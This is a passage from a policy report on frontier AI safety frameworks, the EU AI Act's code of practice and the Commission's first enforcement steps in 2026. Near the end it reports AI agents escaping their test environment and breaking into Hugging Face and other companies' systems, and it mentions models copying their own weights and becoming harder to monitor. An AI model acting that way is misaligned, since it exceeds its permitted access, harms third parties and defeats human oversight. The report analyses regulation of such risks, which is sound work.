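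Under the Seoul commitments, companies should set thresholds clear enough to tell when a model has crossed them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps, including pausing development. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

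These scores rate what companies wrote, and their conduct could be better or worse. According to the assessment, the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. No study has yet checked each promise in the frameworks against company conduct, even to the limited extent that Wang and colleagues managed for the White House pledges.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

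The Seoul commitments also allow the approaches in their eight numbered paragraphs to evolve with the science, provided that a company publicly explains any change and its reasons. Read literally, the clause lets a company withdraw even the promise in the fourth paragraph not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a change of roughly this kind to its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the earliest safety frameworks. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge and relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The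 end of voluntary pauses*.

The case for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. The public would then be no safer, and the careful company would have less influence over how the technology develops.

However, the condition is weak because Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and because it is least likely to have such a lead in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The pledge may therefore lapse when it would be most useful. A company that drops its own pledge because a rival is close also gets nothing from that rival in return, unlike the developers in Han and colleagues' race model, who bind each other. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do.

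Other frameworks contain a related idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company releases a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, a second could reason that its own equally dangerous model adds little to the existing risk. A third could then compare itself with the first two. Each decision can be defended this way, but together they allow a level of danger that all three companies might have rejected at the start.

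Anthropic at least made its revision easy to see. The company has published a marked-up comparison for every change to the policy since version 2.2, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Most changes to safety frameworks are harder to follow. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and asked whether readers could learn what had changed from the company's own account of each revision.

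Companies' accounts did not make clear what had happened to the commitment in 64% of the important changes. The figure was 30% under a looser test that accepts any account mentioning the right group of commitments. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left 70% of these unclear, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. Companies also replaced nine files with different text under the same web address or version label.

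These numbers are less reliable than they look. One of Anthropic's Claude AI models did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted most of the rest after a spot check. No second person coded the documents independently. When a revision made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker, which raises the share of revisions classed as weaker. The direction of the result still fits the earlier assessment, which also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

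A marked-up comparison makes a revision visible but does not prevent it. A company that openly withdraws a voluntary pledge may lose some trust, but it faces no other penalty.

### How much of this became law

Safety frameworks offer considerable evidence for Wildeford's view that voluntary practices prepare the way for law. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Seoul commitments then spread the practice, and both California's law and the European code of practice now require frameworks. In a passage of the California statute that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes, legislators found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice voluntarily, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

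The White House pledges contributed less directly. They did not commit companies to writing frameworks or setting thresholds, but the Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight subjects of the pledges as current best practice. Within days of the July announcement, four signatories of the pledges founded the Frontier Model Forum, where companies could compare their methods.

The defence of voluntary pledges as a step towards regulation is weaker in Washington. When the second group of companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". President Biden followed them with an executive order, which President Trump revoked, and in September 2026 the federal government negotiated another voluntary accord. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023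 whether the pledges would help or block regulation. The American record can't answer that question, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the pledges.

When lawmakers adopted the practice, they also adopted some of its faults. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Legal backing does not make a company's promise that it "may consider" pausing any easier to enforce.

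The company also keeps the right to edit its framework. Under California's law, it must publish a materially changed framework with a justification within thirty days, and signatories of the European code must send each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. As Zhu points out, neither requires a list of every commitment that changed. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does itemise changes across four versions, but the three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the list against them. Zhu proposes a legal duty to itemise every change. That would make it much harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed, but it could still legally do so openly.

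## The European Union's code of practice: how it was negotiated and what it binds

The European Union's AI Act gives legal backing to the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. It places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, and a code of practice describes one way to meet those duties.

### The duties in the Act and the status of the code

The Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the first two duties don't apply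 to models that meet the Act's conditions for free and open-source release.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

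Neither article goes into much detail. Article 55, for example, requires a provider to assess systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The code fills these gaps. A provider that follows it can cite this to demonstrate compliance, while any other provider must show that it complies by what the Act calls alternative adequate means.

A provider that follows the code is not presumed to comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with these obligations under the AI Act". The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, also states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity",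 under which authorities would treat a company as compliant unless they could show otherwise. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, contradicts both texts when it says that regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the code meet the Act's requirements.

The difference could matter in an investigation. If a signatory runs every test the code asks for but overlooks a danger it should have noticed, the Commission could still find a breach of Article 55. A signatory also seems able to depart from the code without breaking the law. For example, the code gives it five business days to send its safety framework to the AI Office, but Article 55 contains no such deadline.

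Article 56 gave companies a reason to want a code. If no adequate code had been ready when the duties began on 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules on all providers. This threat differs from the one in Segerson and Miceli's model, where a firm that refuses an agreement may escape regulation altogether. The European legislature had already passed the law. It was still undecided who would write the details, but the Commission could have done so without another statute.

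That threat largely disappeared once the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate. The Act originally also allowed the Commission to approve a code formally, which would give the code general validity within the Union. The 2026 regulation removed this power from 27 July because, according to its preamble, formal approval is not strictly necessary for a code with limited legal effect. The Commission must still monitor whether the code achieves its objectives and publish its assessment of the code's adequacy.

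### A year of drafting

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. Over three rounds of consultation, the experts received more than 1,600 written submissions and held 40 workshops.

Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Nine of the thirteen experts chaired or vice-chaired the three groups that wrote the safety chapter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. The European arrangement resembles that paper's proposal, with broad duties in law from the start and more specific requirements in a text that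 is easier to revise.

Companies commented on the drafts but did not write them. Their main leverage was that they could refuse to sign, because a code without the leading developers would have been of little use to the AI Office.

The drafts changed in form as well as content. In the note to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver (2025) and the other chairs explained that they had focused on refining commitments, measures and key performance indicators, and had not yet made the parts fit together or easy to understand. The final code kept the commitments and measures but not the indicators. This made the text shorter, but the indicators would have given a supervisor something definite to check.

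In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the earlier objectives and opened the last round of feedback, which included a survey and workshops for providers. That spring, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that such workshops gave large AI companies privileged access to the drafters. In its account of the process, the Commission stresses how many people took part and that independent experts wrote the drafts.

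A drafter who wants to know whether a test is feasible has to ask the companies that run such tests, since few of the other participants could have answered. But this reliance also lets companies overstate their costs, and written comments from civil society are a weak check on claims that companies make in separate meetings. Readers can't tell from the number of submissions whose comments changed the text.

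The code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the duties began. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final version, five of them on copyright. Another three are in the transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*). The remaining 32 are in the safety chapter, although it applies to far fewer companies than the other two.

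Many of these safety measures resemble what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with leading AI companies' voluntary commitments and practices. When a company already follows a measure, signing the code adds no immediate safety, but it may discourage the company from dropping the practice later, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

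### From safety framework to release

The safety chapter has ten commitments, and a developer goes through most of them in order. Suppose a developer plans to release a model that might help users make a pathogen.

A developer first needs a safety framework. In it, the developer must set out and justify its criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. For each risk with such tiers, the developer estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the developer must give its assumptions. These estimates give the AI Office advance warning of dangerous capabilities.

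Under the code, a developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The developer must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A new developer that used all the time available could send its framework about a week before release, leaving officials very little time to study it.

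The developer next identifies the model's systemic risks. It must consider four for every model in this group: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It looks for others by considering the types of risk in the code's appendix, past incidents, and what it knows about similar models. It then writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. The code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so one company might write two pages about pathogens and another fifty, and both could claim to have followed the measure.

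To analyse each risk, the developer gathers information from outside the model, such as scientific literature and incident databases. It also tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates the risk. In the pathogen case, it might test whether the model helps novices plan laboratory work and consider how many people could obtain the necessary materials. It must run lighter tests throughout development at trigger points it chooses, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. It must also carry out a full assessment at least before release.

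The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough or the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal at first. In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluation is still a developing field and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent, and it plans to take this into account in enforcement. If necessary, the AI Office will work on a common approach.

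The developer then compares its estimates with its own risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the first step. Some safeguards, such as training the model to refuse questions about pathogens, affect what the model does or who can use it. Others protect the model's weights from theft. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code's security requirements cover physical security and insider risk as well as computer networks.

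The code creates no licence, so the developer does not need the AI Office's approval for this decision. The developer sends the Office a model report explaining what it did, and officials can ask questions or investigate. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the code is a management-based rule, so the regulator has to judge whether the developer's effort was good enough.

That judgement is a little easier because signatories accept that they will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a risk. This standard rises as methods improve, without anyone redrafting the code. However, it is only as good as current practice, and the assessment of twelve safety frameworks described earlier found even the best practice inadequate.

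### After release

The developer has to keep monitoring the model once it is on the market and report serious incidents. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

Two features of the code should make reporting more likely. Signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one of a company's reasons to keep quiet. They also have to record relevant information before anything goes wrong, because logs may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. A victim may not notice a break-in, so a duty on the developer works better than one on the victim would. However, the AI Office still depends on the developer to find and report the incident.

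The developer reviews its framework every 12 months, or sooner if something important changes. It must list and explain any failures to follow the framework since the last review. In principle this is useful, because an official who later discovers an unlisted failure would have evidence that the review was careless or dishonest. But the company writes the list and has an interest in keeping it short.

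Each update to the framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. This requirement matters for companies such as xAI, which Zhu found had not explained its revisions. However, the public may not be able to see every change.

The eighth commitment requires developers to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, the board might oversee the work, the executive in charge of a model might own its risks, a risk officer might support and monitor that executive, and internal auditors might provide assurance by checking the whole arrangement. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

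The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, studies this commitment. It focuses on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification, and interprets them by their ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose. It also considers practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist and a list of priorities for companies.

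The assurance role may change most, because many companies' frameworks had not involved internal auditors. An auditor who reports to the board can discover that a product team shortened its tests, which an official who reads the model report probably can't. The role resembles the compliance group that Braithwaite proposed, but lacks the threat of prosecution.

### Who signed, and who refused

Twenty-one companies had signed the whole code by September 2026, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

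The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026. By September, eight had left, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures on its page. None of the eight was a frontier developer, so their departure makes little difference to systemic risk. The number of signatures is a poor measure of the code's reach, because the safety chapter applies to only a handful of companies.

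Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The Commission says the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones.

The Commission is formally right, since Meta broke no law by refusing to sign. But Kaplan's objection has some merit in practice, because the Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the code. Meta may therefore have to justify its departures from a text it never accepted. Its complaint about uncertainty is harder to assess. Signing gives a company more certainty than refusing does, but less than a presumption of conformity would.

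xAI objected to other parts of the package. It said that it supported AI safety, but it described the copyright provisions as overreach and considered other requirements harmful to innovation. Because companies can sign the chapters separately, xAI could accept the safety measures without accepting the rest. It has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. For anyone mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, this was a good result. If the code had been a single package, a dispute over training data might have kept xAI out of the safety chapter as well.

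### What changes when a company signs

Signing the code mainly affects how the AI Office supervises a company. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its alternative measures to the AI Office. The Commission warns that such a company may also get more requests for information and for access to evaluate its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. These requests could continue throughout a model's life. When the Commission sets a fine, it may also count a company's commitments under the code in its favour.

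The extra scrutiny gives developers a reason to sign, but only up to a point. Suppose the code's safety measures would cost a developer $30 million a year more than its own plan, while refusing to sign would cost it $20 million a year in legal work and answers to the AI Office. If the AI Office accepts the developer's own plan as adequate, refusing is $10 million cheaper. If the AI Office tells the developer to spend another $15 million on safety, refusing costs $35 million and signing is cheaper. A demanding code therefore works only if officials are also demanding towards companies that don't sign. If officials accept weak alternatives, companies have little reason to sign a code that requires much more than they would do anyway.

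Signatories also got some leniency at the start. The code came out too close to the date the duties began for companies to put every measure in place in time, so the AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith while they caught up. The Commission's pages differ on how far this went. On one, the Commission says that during the first year the AI Office will not consider signatories that are still catching up to have broken their commitments or reproach them for violating the Act. On another, it says only that the AI Office will not "necessarily" consider the commitments broken. The leniency mattered less because the Commission had no power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026.

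A signatory can withdraw at any time, so in that respect the code is as voluntary as the White House pledges. But a company that withdraws from the code still has duties under the Act, and it has to find another way to demonstrate that it meets them. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without explaining itself to any government, but it would have to explain itself to the AI Office if it left the code.

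### How the code can change

The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. If the text changes, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so having signed the old one doesn't commit a company to stricter measures. Each revision therefore starts a new negotiation in which the leading developers can again threaten to stay out. By the first revision, the AI Office should know more about their practices than the drafters did in 2024, since it will have read two years of frameworks and model reports.

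The interpretation of the code can change faster than its text. Signatories have agreed to read the safety chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. Officials could use such guidance to define words such as "appropriate" more precisely, for example by stating how detailed a scenario about pathogens should be. The guidance could affect companies without their having to sign anything new.

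The European Commission accepts that its guidelines on the AI Act are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that disagreed with the AI Office could go to court, where a judge might interpret a vague measure more leniently than the officials do.

Much of the everyday interpretation may happen in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. It is meant to help signatories apply the code consistently, so developers who understand a measure differently can agree on one reading there with the AI Office. This could keep a careful company from losing ground to a rival that reads the same words more loosely. The taskforce also gives the companies another chance to shape what the code requires, this time without the hundreds of outside participants who commented on the drafts.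 Minutes recording which readings the taskforce adopted, and why, would let outsiders see whether its interpretations were becoming weaker.

The code may also influence developers outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it might shape expectations elsewhere. Most of the signatories relevant to systemic risk are American, and a company that has built a testing process for the European market has little reason to use a weaker one for the same model in the United States.

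Under the Act, harmonised standards are supposed to replace the code. Following those standards will give a company a presumption of conformity, which following the code does not. The AI Office would then have to show that a developer that had followed the standard was still in breach, so a vague measure would do more harm in a standard than it does in the code.

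## The first European enforcement steps, August to December 2026

Companies that provide general-purpose models had to comply with the AI Act for a year before anyone could punish them for a breach. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate these companies, require changes and impose fines, and its AI Office began using that power later that month. By early December the Office had sent at least two rounds of questions, but no fine, order or other formal decision against a model provider under the Act had been publicly reported.

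### From dialogue to recall

The mildest step is a technical compliance dialogue, in which AI Office staff discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces risks. These talks began in 2025 and carry no penalty. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient.

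The first formal power is the request for information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, officials can demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and anything else they need to judge whether the company complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

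If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The article does not mention visits to a developer's offices. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises finished AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. Officials might therefore be able to visit a developer to examine its chatbot, but they have only the access described in Article 92 for the underlying model.

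*Article 93* lets the European Commission request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the Union. The Commission can also request that a company restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company that does not comply with these requests.

One clause of Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which concerns the European representatives of foreign companies, but it oddly omits the safety duties in Article 55. If officials think a developer hasn't done enough to test whether its model could help someone work with pathogens, they can't use that clause, as the article is written, to require more tests. They would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, although they could fine the developer for breaching Article 55 without doing either.

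The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

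The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer to its first letter, without waiting for the other steps to fail. But the Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedural rules for fines, and these were still in draft in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft gives the Commission five years to act, and that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. If the period began in January 2027 and officials took one of those steps in January 2030, the Commission would have until January 2035. Such a long period suits slow technical cases, but a fine that may come eight years after a breach deters less than one that comes within months.

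These powers do not yet reach models put on the market before 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply, according to the copy of Article 111 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### How an offer becomes binding

Article 93 also lets the Commission turn a negotiated promise into a legal duty. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can adopt a decision that makes the offer binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

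For example, an evaluation might find that users can easily get past a model's safeguards against questions about pathogens. The developer could offer to strengthen them and to give outside testers eight weeks with each later version. If the Commission accepts the offer in a binding decision, the developer avoids a longer case, and the AI Office gets a precise duty in place of Article 55's general one. The developer can withdraw from the code but not from that decision.

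This is the closest thing in the Act to the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model, and it depends on the company believing that the Commission would otherwise use its powers.

The information gap also means that officials may close a case in exchange for safeguards the developer had already planned, and so gain nothing. Outsiders might notice this, but Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to consult them on an offer. Article 101 doesn't list the breach of a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission would probably treat a breach as an infringement of the Act or a failure to carry out a requested measure, but no court has ruled on this.

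Commitments under the code of practice have a smaller legal effect. Article 101 requires the Commission to take them into account when it sets a fine, along with any binding commitments under Article 93, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. A company that followed the code carefully and still missed a danger has a good argument for a lower fine. A signatory that promised outside testing and skipped it is in a worse position, because it can hardly claim it didn't know what officials expected.

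### The requests of August

The AI Office could easily start with the required summaries of training content, because anyone can check whether a provider has published one. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab found that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began, which suggests that the approaching deadline had some effect. The 20 models it judged to be missing a summary did not include those with a 2027 deadline.

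Published accounts disagree about when the first formal requests went out. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, Mondaq gives 29 August, and others mention 1 September. Mätzler's date is almost certainly right. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported by 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The 1 September date is when the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

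In one group of letters, on safety and security, the AI Office asked how companies protect their models, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. The other group went to companies that had published no training summary and had not taken part in the informal talks. These companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law and supply the missing summaries. In this second group, at least, the AI Office reserved its formal power for companies that had stayed out of the informal talks, which is broadly in line with the enforcement pyramid.

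Reports differ on the number of recipients. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright letters alone. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying in October that about 10 companies received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data. "More than 30" is therefore probably the approximate total for both groups.

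Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional, but Article 91 obliges model providers to answer, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. Mondaq explains that companies can decline to answer a simple request when it is about a finished AI system.

Virkkunen said officials had also enclosed guidance with the letters on how to carry out an external evaluation, because the models have become so hard to assess that evaluators need expertise and enough time. A company that receives this guidance will find it harder to argue later that a rushed test was good enough.

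At first the Commission did not name the recipients. The Ukrainian news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that these were only requests for information and that dialogue continued. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

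### The Hugging Face incident and the questions that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents running on two of its models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. More than 700 agents took part in the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

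Both developers told the Commission before they told the public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying on 31 July that the Commission was in contact with the developers and would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies in Europe, criticised Europe's response as silence.

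The AI Office sent formal questions with the August letters. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, reports that the office did so because it had judged the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Several outlets called this an investigation, which is probably too strong, since in November Virkkunen still described investigations as something the Commission could start later.

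By then every company had answered the August questions on safety, and officials were analysing the replies. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. The office also asked for information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

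Virkkunen explained the extra questions by saying that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

A legal duty to report evidently gave officials more information than they would otherwise have had. Yet three months after the Commission gained its powers, it was still asking two of the best-known developers how many incidents they had had. The threat of a fine for a misleading answer can discourage a company from hiding an incident, but it can't reveal one the company never noticed. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a confidential whistleblower channel that the AI Office has also set up, which may bring in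 cases that staff know about but managers haven't reported.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the incident. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees. The official accepted that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but argued that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

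The lawyers' reading of the words is more natural. A company puts a model on the market when it decides to supply it, and nobody at OpenAI decided to supply anything to Hugging Face. According to the preamble to the Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exclusion doesn't remove a company's duties once it markets a product that came out of its research. That passage is also about products and doesn't mention escapes.

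The official's reading fits the purpose of the law better. Providers of the most capable models must address systemic risks, including loss of control, and a break-in does the same harm whether or not the model responsible was still in development. If the exclusion covered escapes, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments before release with no duty under the Act to contain them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has also said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

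The dispute may matter less for some models. If a developer was already selling the same model in Europe when the test went wrong, it can't rely on an exclusion for the period before release. If it releases the model later, it must first assess the model's risks, and it could hardly leave out an attack the model had carried out. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the code, which requires lighter tests throughout development. The case is harder if a model escapes and its developer never releases it. The Commission might then have no breach to punish, and only the Court of Justice can settle that question.

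The companies have so far answered the AI Office's questions, so the issue hasn't reached a judge. It probably will if the Commission tries to fine one of them over an incident in testing. Officials who doubt their legal position have a reason to negotiate instead, and a developer's lawyers will know this.

### Dialogue or early penalties

Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups, including the French organisation SaferAI, wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that they urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement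 for years. By her count, the AI Office had only about 35 people working on enforcement, and she wanted it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue".

In November a second group, which included the Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to the European Council, where the heads of government meet. Uuk reports that they asked the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

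The AI Office has good reasons to start with talks. It learns more from companies that cooperate, and the methods for testing these models are immature. A badly prepared fine could fail in court, and losing its first case would weaken its threat against every other developer. Four months is also a short time to read the replies, evaluate a model and hear the company's defence.

But the enforcement pyramid depends on developers believing that the Commission will escalate, and none has yet seen it do more than ask questions. The letter writers are right that this can't continue indefinitely. Their second demand seems more urgent than an early fine, because officials can't tell which company deserves a fine if they can't verify the replies. An evaluation under Article 92 would show that the Commission is prepared to escalate and would give it evidence that didn't come from the developer.

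American politics makes it riskier for the Commission to escalate enforcement. President Trump has attacked European penalties on American technology companies. In 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would pay "a very big price". He would probably react the same way to a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic.

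No public evidence shows that this pressure has held the AI Office back, and the Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes penalise an American company anyway. The pressure may also have eased a little. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. On 2 December the Commission sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An AI Act ban on such systems took effect that day, but the Commission sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, an older law it has more experience enforcing.

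## California and New York: laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

California and New York require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, and forbid it to mislead anyone about the framework. Neither state writes a safety standard itself or approves the frameworks. This differs from Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which firms also write their own rules but a regulator has to approve them.

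A company can therefore break the law by falling slightly short of an ambitious framework, while a rival with an undemanding one complies.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, after the technology industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).
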